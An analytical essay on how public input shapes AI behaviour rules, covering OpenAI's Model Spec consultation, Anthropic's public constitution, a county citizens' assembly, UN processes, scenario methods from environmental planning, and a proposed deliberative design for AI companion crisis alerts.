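A developer can write a proposal into its behaviour document without its models following it. In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the same admission about the version published a year later. Finding out whether a model follows an amended rule requires testing it on many prompts before and after the amendment. OpenAI does not seem to have published such a test for the changes that came from the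 public.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals from its 2025 exercise into clarifications, for behaviour that already fit the Model Spec's principles but that its wording left unclear, and changes of principle, for behaviour that those principles did not support. It adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

The table follows OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI consulting. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions, but both are based on OpenAI's announcement, so they are not independent. OwnYourAI calls the first decision "one of the adopted changes", so there were probably others.

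| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject | Adopted | It clarified a permission that the Spec already contained |
| Let models write more tailored political content | Set aside | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Let models write erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

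The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A reader could have taken "general" to mean that a model should not write a leaflet against one particular mayor. The new wording makes clear that the permission depends on the audience. A model may write a leaflet attacking one politician if it is for the whole town, but the permission does not cover a letter that uses details of a widow's life to win her vote.

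This clarification states more explicitly than before that the permission is for political content aimed at broad audiences. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, so some may consider it a step backwards. OpenAI doesn't know what they think because it did not show them the final proposals.

OpenAI had a good reason for refusing the second proposal. But the only change in the table that it adopted is also the one that altered its position least, as one would expect if it adopted proposals selectively.

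OpenAI had said it would be less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those at what was then the platform level. In the October 2025 version, nobody can override root rules through instructions to the model, and only OpenAI can override system rules, which include the restriction on erotica. Developers and users can override most of the rules below those. OpenAI's red lines, which apply to all its models, include not allowing their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation, so allowing tailored political content would have come close to crossing one of them.

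These decisions fit the warning, but they don't show that OpenAI made them because of a rule's position in its hierarchy. OpenAI places rules high in the hierarchy partly because breaking them could do serious harm, and it might have refused the same proposals because of that risk, wherever the rules ranked. Separating the two explanations would require comparing proposals of similar risk about rules at different levels, and three known decisions are far too few for that.

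The 2025 panel may deserve little of the credit if OpenAI eventually permits erotica for adults. In a comment in the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI writes that many users and developers had already supported a "grown-up mode" after the Spec's first version came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to provide one. The panel's support may have strengthened that existing plan.

### Two passages of uncertain origin

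Two other passages in the October 2025 Spec resemble results of the exercise. Participants had disagreed with the model that applied the Spec about criticism of pseudoscience, among other things. The October version includes an example in which the model should write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful when a user asks for one. OpenAI's researcher had also inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. In the root-level section on self-harm, OpenAI now tells its models to respond to indirect expressions as carefully as to explicit ones when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life.

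Neither passage credits the participants. The self-harm rule is particularly hard to attribute because OpenAI was by then facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and so had an obvious reason to write such a rule without asking the public. If the rule came from the exercise, it would show that public input can affect even the highest level of the Spec. The rule also requires the model to be more careful, which internal safety reviewers would presumably accept more readily than a request to permit something.

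An earlier exercise has the same problem. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour, and says they informed some of the changes, but doesn't identify which ones. An outsider therefore can't check the claim or count it as uptake. A company that wants credit for using public input could easily link participants' responses to the sentences they influenced.

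### Why 80% agreement does not measure influence

OpenAI found roughly 80% agreement between participants and a model applying the Spec. This figure measures similarity, not the participants' influence, because the model applied the Spec as it was before OpenAI changed it in response to the exercise. In the lake town, the council's draft plan might likewise match most of what residents want because the councillors fish and swim there too.

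To estimate influence, one has to compare the document that resulted from the consultation with the one the developer would have published otherwise. If *A* is the rate at which the public agrees with a document, then the public's effect on agreement is

$$\text{effect} = A_{\text{with consultation}} - A_{\text{without consultation}}$$

Suppose one developer starts with 80% agreement, consults the public and changes nothing. Another starts at 50%, consults the public and revises its document until agreement reaches 65%. If neither would have changed anything without consulting, the consultation raised agreement by 15 percentage points for the second developer and not at all for the first, even though the first still has the more popular document. OpenAI could make a useful start on measuring this effect by running its ranking model on the amended Spec and publishing the new figure next to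 the old one, though some of the difference could come from changes the company had already planned.

Even as a measure of similarity, the 80% figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, each set of four contained six pairs, and random rankings would agree on three of them, or 50%, on average. Agreement of 80% would be just under five of the six pairs.

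An average also doesn't show whose views differ. It could be the same whether everyone disagreed with the Spec on about one pair in six, or most people agreed with it almost completely while a minority disagreed most of the time. The second possibility would be much more worrying.

Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, but few people would want a dishonest or unfair chatbot. People disagreed mostly about politics, sex and pseudoscience, where a developer has harder choices to make. If OpenAI had selected more prompts on politics, average agreement would probably have been lower, even with the same participants and the same Spec.

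### Did the public's changes survive the 2026 reorganisation?

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company also removed most of its detailed style guidance. It added a section on human oversight and another on how models should use memories and earlier conversations (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

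These accounts do not make clear whether the three passages linked to the 2025 exercise survived. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Cornelißen both summarise the changes, but neither traces the wording on political persuasion or the other two passages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy fundamentally the same. The three passages had a fairly good chance of surviving, because most of the deleted material was style guidance and none of them is about style.

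Mowshowitz points out, however, that OpenAI's "style" changes removed whole sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If OpenAI can remove a principle like that as a matter of style, it could remove one that participants cared about in the same way. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Spec online, so anyone can check whether a particular sentence is still there, but only OpenAI can say whether that sentence came from the public.

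These accounts also give no sign that OpenAI consulted the public on the five values before publishing them. Constantin reports that the company is now asking people where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes, and Newsroom America mentions feedback only as a way to improve later versions. OpenAI may have drawn on the 2025 responses or held a consultation that the press did not report, but if it had asked a thousand people about the new structure, it would have had good reason to say so.

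Asking for comments after publication is better than not asking, because people can respond to a complete text instead of four replies to a prompt. But the people who answer an open invitation are self-selected, and most of them probably already follow AI closely. They are also commenting on a structure that OpenAI has already chosen, so they could more easily persuade the company to adjust an example than to replace one of the five values.

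### The publicly trained model and Anthropic's later constitutions

After the 2023 exercise, Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. Huang and colleagues found the public model less biased on nine social dimensions, including age, disability and religion. The two models scored about the same on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer.

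The experiment showed that a company could train a working model on principles it had not written. The reduction in bias is encouraging, but public authorship may not have caused it. The two constitutions differed in content and wording, and Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing the same principles themselves. Anthropic estimated that about half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. Like the 80% figure, this measures similarity rather than public influence, since Anthropic wrote its constitution before the public wrote theirs.

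When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from Collective Constitutional AI encouraging respect for disability rights. The report appeared in the models' model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. Anthropic did not replace its standard constitution with the public one.

Anthropic's adoption of a disability rights principle from the public constitution is the clearest case of a developer using public input, because the company named the change, its source and the models it applied to. It is also fairly good evidence that the input had influence, because Anthropic had already written a constitution without this principle, which gives some record of what it had chosen by itself. But the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, about half of them apparently new to Anthropic, and the company named only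 this one as adopted. Few people would object to respecting disability rights, so adopting the principle probably didn't require Anthropic to give up anything it wanted.

The disability principle is hard to trace with confidence from the 2023 document to Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, because the first was a list of principles and the second mostly explains how Claude should think and why. The 2026 constitution may keep the public's idea without the sentence that expressed it. But Anthropic did not open that constitution to public input, so even then it may have arrived at the idea independently.

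### Snohomish County's response

The Snohomish county council promised its assembly a fuller response than OpenAI promised its participants. According to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, a Daily Herald editorial from before the assembly met, the council would consider the recommendations and hold public hearings. It would then be expected to say which proposals it would and would not implement, and why. The Irish government responded similarly to its assembly on biodiversity.

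When the assembly finished in June 2026, the council said it would take the recommendations seriously and try to adopt them into law, according to Cascade PBS (2026). In July, KNKX reported a slightly weaker promise to consider adopting them. The council does not seem to have published its decisions by early December. So far, the 35 recommendations have reached only the lowest degree, in which officials receive them.

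A delay of five or six months is not unreasonable. The Irish government did not respond to its assembly until the year after the assembly finished. The council also has to turn proposals written by 29 residents into rules its departments can follow, and hearings take time.

Telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system is cheap and popular, so the council might have required it without an assembly. An oversight board that includes residents would cost money and restrict what officials can do. If the council responds by creating one, that will be much stronger evidence that the assembly changed the council's mind, even if the council rejects half of the other recommendations.

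### The United Nations and the demand for a citizens' track

Campaigners are still asking for an international process for public input. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance over two days in Geneva in July 2026, and the co-chairs invited written submissions beforehand. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, replied on behalf of the Citizens' Track on AI and a partner that the Dialogue should make use of the public's desire to be included. The Citizens' Track wants a commitment to build public participation into AI governance. It warns that without this commitment, both the use of AI and the rules for it will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

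The campaign launched that July at a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute, whose co-organisers included universities, foundations and civil society groups (Connected by Data, 2026). The United Nations does not appear to have formally answered the campaign's demand.

The United Nations has promised a different kind of inclusion, describing the Dialogue on its web page as a platform where "all governments and stakeholders" will meet and every country has a seat. Organised groups can use such a platform. After the first session, for example, five coalitions of civil society organisations published joint recommendations for later sessions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). A Bangladeshi farmer chosen by lot could not do the same unless somebody created a place for her. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the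 Dialogue as a response to growing inequalities of power between governments and among stakeholders. The citizens' track is meant to address a further inequality, between stakeholders and everyone else.

Even if the United Nations agreed to a citizens' track, uptake would still take time. Governments use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, not to pass binding rules. Officials persuaded by citizens' recommendations would still have to change their own countries' laws. The campaign would then need to follow the recommendations into particular countries, because a mention in a summary of the Dialogue would count as citation rather than uptake.

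### Amending a document and reversing the amendment

A developer can act much faster than a county or the United Nations. When OpenAI announced the results of its exercise in August 2025, it expected to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Spec. OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that added guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and removed guidance for older models. The company reorganised the whole document about ten weeks later. In Snohomish County, the council would have to hold hearings and vote before any recommendation became law.

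The developer can also remove a passage as easily as add one. OpenAI needs only its own approval, whereas a council normally has to vote again in public to repeal an ordinance, and former assembly members can attend and object. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a blog post for every update, although it does publish the successive versions and a changelog. Someone therefore has to compare the versions to notice what is missing.

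In the October 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz found this as a single line in the changelog. He relays an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do, and that may well be right. But a similar change could weaken a rule that came from the public, and the participants would be unlikely to hear about it.

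Quick reversal also has advantages. If a rule the public wanted turned out to help scammers, a developer should be able to withdraw it the same day, whereas a council might be stuck with a bad ordinance for months. But a developer can use the same procedure to remove a rule that is inconvenient or whose origin nobody remembers.

Frequent revision is a risk even if the developer acts in good faith. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of removing any given passage, wherever it came from. The probability that the passage survives six revisions is

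$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If the staff who revise the document didn't know which passages the public had asked for, nearly half of the public's contributions would be gone by then, even if nobody at the company had wanted to undo them.

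## How far do the environmental lessons carry over to AI?

Some lessons from environmental exercises are about who attends a meeting and how they treat each other, and these should hold for any topic. A confident speaker can silence a shy one as easily in a discussion of chatbots as in one about fisheries, and a random sample of fifty people will leave out a small group just as often. Other lessons depend on the place, the decision-maker or the time available, which are all different for AI.

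### A lake and a chatbot

Of the 23 exercises that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared, 21 worked at a local scale. Organisers of a local exercise can draw up a reasonable list of the people a decision will affect. The lessons about missing participants matter even more for AI, because a developer with users around the world can't draw up such a list. The benefits to relationships matter less, because two members of a global online panel will almost certainly never meet again, while the upstream farmer and the head of the owners' association will.

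People who share a place also have to compromise, because a lake can't be both open and closed to the public. A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, so its developer doesn't need a worldwide majority to settle its tone. The developer does need a common rule when the person at risk isn't the user, such as when someone asks for messages that would manipulate particular voters. When a public body uses AI in one place, as Snohomish County does for its 911 calls, the lessons about who takes part apply almost unchanged.

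People also know less about AI than residents know about their lake. The woman who lives on her catch could correct a visiting scientist about where the fish are, but few people could say how a model answers a thousand strangers or what next year's model will do. They do know how technology affects their own lives, and someone with a stutter can describe what automated phone systems are like for her. The case for local knowledge is therefore stronger for the effects of AI than for the technology itself. Participants have to rely on the organisers' briefing to understand the technology, which makes the lessons about framing more important.

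Participants can try out a model that follows the rules they propose, whereas residents cannot visit a lake as it will be after twenty dry summers. In the mental health workshops with OpenAI that Feng and colleagues observed, the experts wrote a rule to stop the model from minimising a user's feelings, but never saw how a model behaved under it. One of them said that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". A developer could have let the experts talk to a model that followed their rule on the same day.

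### Companies, release dates and tests

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should have a right to shape the AI systems that affect them. They divide participation into tiers. In the company-led tier, the company largely controls model behaviour and the choice of training data, and the public has only as much influence as the company gives it. They also think ideas from urban planning need adapting, because AI systems are more opaque than cities and change faster.

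Residents who dislike what a council did with their recommendations can vote against it, but chatbot users can only complain or leave. Outside oversight and published reasons for decisions therefore matter more when a company runs the process. There is less need to recruit the decision-maker, because the developer usually both runs the process and decides what to do with the results.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec so often, though, that a year-long exercise on the wording of one rule could easily finish after the rule had been removed. This weakens the advice to spend five or ten years on a single process, but not the advice to keep in repeated contact. It is also a reason to choose questions that will last, such as whether a model should keep a teenager's secret from her parents. That question will matter for any model that teenagers use, while whether a particular reply is too long may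 not matter in six months.

Developers can measure some effects much more easily than environmental researchers can. A developer can test a model before and after changing a rule and have the results the same day, whereas the lake town has no second lake for comparison. *Existing evidence on the use of participatory scenarios in ecological restoration*, a survey of the research, found that few publications reported how scenarios had contributed to planning. Developers have less excuse for not measuring their results. But such a test shows only whether the model follows the rule. It is as hard as in environmental work to find out whether public input led to the rule, or whether a lonely user is better off after a year of talking to the model.

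### What could happen and what should happen

The most important difference is the purpose. Most environmental exercises explore what could happen to a place, while AI consultations gather views on what a model should do or what a government should allow. Organisers who can write plausible scenarios may therefore still not know how to find out what people value.

Environmental scenario exercises are less exploratory than researchers' descriptions suggest. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues found that research teams most often called their approach strictly exploratory. But most of the exercises were funded as sustainability research and reflected its unstated values, and researchers gave scenarios names like "Balance brings beauty" and "Enjoyment Brings Misery". Participants may think they are discussing what could happen, even though these names already indicate which future to prefer.

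*The role of values in future scenarios* reviews 460 scenarios, visions and similar works, and finds that the dystopian ones mostly rest on individualistic and materialistic values. The scenario writers chose how each story ended, so this pattern is evidence of what they believe greed leads to, and they may be right or wrong.

Funding can't explain all of this. Harmáčková et al. (2025), in *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, looked at who had helped design scenarios that value nature for itself and for its benefits to society. Government and community participants had helped more often than expected by chance, and experts and academics less often. These values may therefore sometimes come from local people rather than researchers.

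An AI developer has its own interests, above all in having people use its products. If its staff wrote a set of supposedly neutral futures, all of them might have a chatbot in every home and differ only in how well people used it. Participants could choose among these futures, but they couldn't choose one without the chatbots.

One remedy is to state the values openly. For *Tree Value Visions*, researchers turned participants' stories about urban trees into four visions, each deliberately stressing a different way of relating to nature. They call the method subjective, so readers at least know that the visions depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

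Another option is to ask the two questions separately. *A Value Sensitive Scenario Planning Method* describes workshops in which people planning for sea-level rise helped build five scenarios. They also listed what they valued, such as justice and functioning sewers, and considered how each scenario would affect those values and which measures would suit it. An AI consultation could do much the same. But few participatory scenario exercises have assessed values directly, according to *Visioning future treescapes in upland landscapes*, so environmental researchers have little experience with the part AI developers need most.

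### One message in two futures

Scenarios can reveal consequences that people miss when they judge one answer at a time. In a workshop described in *Exploring “big picture” scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, 22 participants ranked futures for the Red River Basin by how desirable they were. They found one future attractive but recognised that it seemed to benefit only people with power.

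The same could happen with a chatbot's reply. Suppose a widow writes late one evening that the chatbot is the only one she can talk to, and asks whether they can talk every night. Participants choose between a reply in which the chatbot promises to be there every night and one in which it keeps her company now but suggests that she ring her sister tomorrow. The organisers show the message first by itself, then in two futures that differ in how easily people can find human company.

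| How participants see the message | What they learn | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | Only what the widow wrote | The promise is kinder, and mentioning her sister sounds like a brush-off |
| In *Quiet Streets* | Millions of people spend their evenings with chatbots. The choir and the card club have closed because too few members came. | If a model makes this promise to everybody, the sister may end up alone too |
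| In *Long Waits* | Young people have moved away, the evening bus has stopped running, and counsellors have a one-year waiting list. | The sister may be out of reach, and the chatbot may be the only company the widow can get |

A rule for a model applies to everyone who writes something similar to this woman's message. That is hard to picture without a story, because the message by itself seems to concern only her. Comparing the futures may also suggest a better reply than either of the original two. The model could ask whether there is anyone nearby she would like to see more of, and suggest a visit only if there is. That reply would do reasonably well in both futures, like the reeds and shrubs along the lake's streams.

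A participant may change her answer after reading *Quiet Streets* because her beliefs about the facts have changed, even if her values haven't. She may have always wanted widows to have friends, and may now believe that chatbots cause card clubs to close. The organisers made up that factual claim, so unless they ask participants whether they believe it, they can't tell whether a new answer reflects different values or different beliefs about the facts.

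They could also steer her without changing any facts about society. *Quiet Streets* could open with neighbours finding the widow three weeks after her death, while the chatbot is still wishing her good evening. This opening would make the future no more likely, but hardly anyone would choose the promise after reading it.

### Do stories change what people think and value?

Vivid stories can change opinions considerably, especially on unfamiliar subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend six or seven minutes writing a story with an AI system about their own lives in a bad future. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was set in a future where cuts to research training had left the writer waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In another, with 894 participants, it was set in a future where a cyberattack had disrupted satellites.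 For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

Writing about the satellite attack raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. If opinions followed a bell curve, a typical participant who wrote would be more supportive than about 70% of those who read the story. For science funding, the effect was only 0.16 compared with reading and 0.10 compared with unrelated writing, and the latter could be due to chance. Among people who knew little about science funding, the two effects were 0.32 and 0.21, while among the rest they were close to zero.

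Ashkinaze and colleagues think that stories change opinions most when those opinions are not yet settled, although they didn't test this directly. Opinions on many AI questions, such as how much money an agent may spend without asking, are probably unsettled, more like opinions on satellite security than on science funding. If so, scenarios could have a large effect on people's answers.

A change of opinion can also be a sign of learning. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the positive comments that the researchers could classify were about discovering hidden dependence on satellites, such as for card payments. A good scenario should teach people this kind of thing. But some participants said they concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Participants' sense of control over their story was also unrelated to their opinions on policy, so organisers couldn't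 detect steering by asking people whether they had felt in control.

Both futures in these experiments were bad, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Hopeful stories may work too. In *Co-created Future Scenarios as a Tool to Communicate Sustainable Development* (Richter, Sumeldan and colleagues, 2021), 109 high school students in the Philippines worked creatively with a best-case, worst-case or business-as-usual story about their coast. Students' intentions to help their community become more sustainable rose, but their sense of responsibility for its problems didn't. The best and worst cases worked better than business as usual. Every student received a story, so we can't tell how much a day of creative work on another subject would have done. Still, the findings suggest why an organiser who wants a strong effect might prefer extreme futures to likely ones.

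Stories don't always change people's positions. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) compares accounts based mainly on personal experience with ones based mainly on opinions. Readers of the experience-based accounts expressed more respect for and trust in people with different perspectives, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but their stances on the issue did not directly shift.

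Studies that ask about values have mixed results. In *Examining ecosystem services and disservices through deliberative socio-cultural valuation*, participants valued a park's benefits and nuisances the same way before and after discussing them. Several of the values changed when researchers asked them to consider future generations, but participants may have been answering for other people rather than changing their own views. A scenario set in 2046 can also change whom people answer for, so a before-and-after comparison is misleading unless they answer on behalf of the same group both times.

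Two environmental projects report changes in how participants saw the future. Zimmermann, Kenter and Wood (2026), in *Values, emotions and views of the future*, studied citizen panels on trees in three British cities. They suggest that deliberating on values and visions affected how optimistic or concerned participants were, partly by reinforcing relevant values. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, is developing a values-based scenario tool and reports that participants' idea of an aspirational future changed considerably during an exercise. This is the developer's account of its own prototype, and it doesn't establish whether the change lasted.

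*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a better way to check whether a change in people's priorities lasts. Participants gave advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire each time. Some of them talked with an AI model before giving advice on the second dilemma, and nobody used AI for the third. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. A single survey straight after the conversation would have detected the shift but missed that it faded. The dilemmas weren't stories about the future, but the result is a warning to any developer that plans to have a model interview people about their values.

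None of these studies measured people's values before and after they compared several futures with AI, which is the evidence a developer would most need.

### Scenarios in AI research

Researchers already use scenarios to ask people about AI and other new technologies. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from the previous ten years, 21 of them mainly about AI, and sorts them by how much say participants had. In three of the papers, the researchers wrote and evaluated the scenarios themselves, without participants.

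| Level | What participants could do | Papers | Papers in which only experts wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment on what they saw | 21 | 19 |
| Include | Change options that researchers had drafted | 13 | 3 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less power than the researchers | 17 | 5 |
| Own | Design the process and decide its outcome, at least as equals | 5 | 0 |

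Some of the experts were participants, such as professionals who would use the technology, so the last column somewhat overstates the researchers' control. Still, the most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn about people's needs and values, and Barnett and colleagues note that this aim tended to go with consultation. Participants therefore often had the least control over the story in the papers closest in purpose to an AI developer's survey.

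The review covers only one library of computing research. Its search terms also left out "scenario planning", the usual name for the method in environmental work, so it may have missed the exercises most like the environmental ones.

Most of the same team also used scenarios to collect ideas for policy. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people in the United States short stories about harms from AI in the news, such as misinformation and addiction. GPT-4 had written the stories, which took place five years in the future. Participants named who should do what to prevent each harm. After merging similar suggestions and removing those that no policy could carry out, the researchers had 228 pairs, each with an actor and an action. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a selection of the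 pairs and how urgent each was.

Participants in the first survey assigned responsibility to government most often, in 27% of the pairs. But government appeared in only 10% of the pairs that the second group placed among the top five priorities for each harm. Fact-checking ranked highest, while bans and major limits on AI generally ranked near the bottom, even though people had suggested them fairly often.

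This is weak evidence that the public doesn't want bans, though a developer might cite it. The samples weren't representative, participants never discussed the proposals, and all the stories were about the news media. Participants also agreed with almost everything. The average rating was 5.65 out of 7, probably because no proposal had a drawback or conflicted with another.

The team chose stories that each isolated one harm, which made them easier to understand but removed most of the trade-offs. Someone could ask newspapers to hire more fact-checkers without seeing a future where the local paper closed because it couldn't pay them.

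*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes an openly normative workshop in which participants pictured the world they wanted to live in ten years from now, then worked backwards to AI governance and design that could lead there. They wanted shared prosperity and less concentrated power over AI, and they identified openness and transparency as essential. People who attend a workshop on openness are presumably inclined to favour it. Starting from a desired future also gave participants little reason to ask how open models would fare in a future they didn't want, such as one where criminals were the most eager to use them.

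## How should a public process on AI values be designed and judged?

Suppose a developer sells an AI companion, a chatbot that adults confide in regularly. One user asks it to keep everything between them, then writes that his family would be better off without him. If the companion suspects danger, when should it override his wish for privacy? The proposed design below would put this question to the British public. Organisers have tried most of its parts, but nobody seems to have combined them all.

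OpenAI already has a partial answer. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets users name another adult in advance. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case and, if they agree, send a short message without details of the chat. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour, and that users can remove their contact at any time. Users of the feature have agreed to it beforehand, so the harder cases are a user who has named nobody and one who seems dangerous to someone else.

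### The decision and who makes it

The developer starts by writing down what it will decide and which executive will decide it. The four decisions here are how strong the suspicion has to be, whom the companion may tell, whether it tells the user first, and whether adults can switch alerts off. If the law settles any of these, the developer says so before inviting anyone. It also publishes its own draft rule, with reasons. Otherwise, it could later claim that something it had always planned was a concession to the public. The evidence for this step comes from case studies, mostly of processes that kept no such record.

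*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for judging how much an organisation uses democratic processes to make decisions, and how good those processes are. This design would presumably get a middling score, because the developer still makes the final decision.

The developer also promises in writing to answer every proposal within 60 days of the final vote. Ireland has a similar rule for its citizens' assemblies. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the Irish government may reject recommendations but has to say why, and it sets a timetable for the ones it accepts. The promise costs little money and makes it harder for the developer to ignore the proposals. The evidence again comes from case studies, and a government that agrees to such a rule may already be more willing to act.

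A separate body, such as a university or a charity that specialises in public participation, should run the process so that the developer can't choose the participants, witnesses or facilitators. The developer should pay the whole fee in advance and answer factual questions when participants ask. Ireland's biodiversity assembly shows that a convener can pay for a process without running it. *Reflections from the Chair* explains that the government provided the money, but the commissioning body stepped back from decisions and a secretariat of seconded civil servants ran the assembly. An AI developer would have to step back further, because the organiser may hope for another contract.

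### The participants

The organiser invites people by post and draws a balanced group from those who accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives 10,000 to 30,000 invitations as typical. In a Finnish trial by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, 671 of 30,000 randomly sampled people took part, or about 2.2%. At that rate, recruiting the 324 people this design requires would take about 14,500 invitations.

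A second draw assigns 180 of them to deliberate and 144 to a comparison group. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Snohomish County assembly, 144 of the 180 would attend the first day, enough for 12 groups of 12, and about 130 would remain at the end.

The comparison group reads the same briefing and answers the same questions, but doesn't discuss them. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether opinions changed because of the discussion or the reading. In an experiment reported in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020), Tanzanians who only watched a video about natural gas learned about as much as those who also spent two days discussing it, but only the people in the discussions detectably changed their opinions on policy.

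Four parallel groups of ten people meet separately from the random sample: survivors of a suicidal crisis, people who have lost a relative to suicide, people who have lived with a controlling partner, and people whom the police have visited during a mental health crisis. A random sample could easily contain too few of them to be heard. Someone with a controlling partner might point out, for example, that the "trusted" contact may be the person she is afraid of. The groups meet before the organiser settles the questions and again before the final vote, but they don't vote because the organiser picked them for their experience rather than at random. The evidence for parallel groups comes from case studies.

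### Scenarios and facilitators

Two experts who disagree each write a future in which the rule they favour does harm. A doctor who supports early alerts might describe a city where the police answer so many false alarms that lonely people stop confiding in anyone. A privacy lawyer might describe a man whose AI companion went six weeks without reporting his plan to hurt his wife. Participants write two more futures, drawing on what the parallel groups have said. In all four, the same user sends the same message. People answer questionnaires about how likely they think each future is and which rule they want.

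This should make the answers less dependent on the organiser's own outlook, which can influence them even when the organiser is trying to be fair. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes a one-hour session with about 30 members of a village Women's Institute. Davies asked them to imagine gradual improvements, hoping to avoid both utopias and disasters. Some participants felt that this pushed them to engage with AI and left little room for rejecting it. Davies also tended to present each fear before the matching hope, to avoid ending on a frightening note, and one participant thought the result was too positive.

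Experiments show that stories can change opinions. But nobody seems to have tested whether experts with opposing views cancel out each other's influence, so that part of the design is a matter of judgement.

The organiser assigns each of the 12 groups its own facilitator by lot. *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland 2010), an earlier version of their experimental study at Yale, reports how often students' votes departed from their original preference. With a neutral moderator, 15 of 90 votes did (17%). When the moderator argued for a change, 25 of 66 did (38%), and when the moderator argued against one, none of 58 did.

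Randomly assigning facilitators to groups prevents anyone from giving the most sceptical group to the most persuasive facilitator, though it doesn't make the facilitators neutral. It also lets evaluators test whether groups moved towards their facilitators' opinions. Facilitators record those opinions before they meet their groups, which avoids a weakness of the São Tomé study, where Humphreys and colleagues recorded them a week afterwards. With only 12 groups, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the test would detect only strong influence.

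### Dissent, final wording and the decision log

Any 12 participants, or any parallel group, can write a minority statement, which the developer must also answer. *Draft citizens’ assembly standards for comment* similarly calls for a minority report where relevant, and for members to help write the main report and present it to decision-makers. Without minority statements, a developer could treat 70% support as agreement and never learn why the others refused.

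Groups may put less pressure on dissenters than expected. *Deliberative Distortions* found only a faint tendency for members of small discussion groups to become more alike, and slight moderation rather than polarisation. But agreeing on a text probably creates more pressure than filling in a questionnaire alone, so participants should vote confidentially. The organiser should publish the vote count for every proposal, including those that fail. Minority statements take a few hours to draft, and the case for them rests mostly on judgement.

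In a single online evening a month after the last weekend, the developer shows participants the wording it would put in its behaviour document, along with replies from a model that follows it. Participants vote on whether the wording matches what they meant. This prevents a repeat of OpenAI's 2025 exercise, in which the company turned people's responses into proposed rules without checking the rules with them. The case for this step rests on judgement and that one example.

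The organiser then keeps a public log of what happens to each proposal. The entries below are invented.

| Proposal | Vote | Developer's earlier draft | Decision and reason | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user before alerting anyone, unless this would endanger another person | 88% | Silent on this | Adopted | Still in force. The model complied in 94% of tests, up from 61%. |
| Call the police only if someone is in immediate physical danger | 79% | Left to the reviewers | Adopted in part, because the law may require a report in other cases | The developer narrowed the exception in March and gave its reasons |
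| Let adults switch alerts off | 54%, with a minority statement from bereaved relatives | Refused | Refused, because people may switch them off during a crisis | Unchanged. The developer will review it in two years. |

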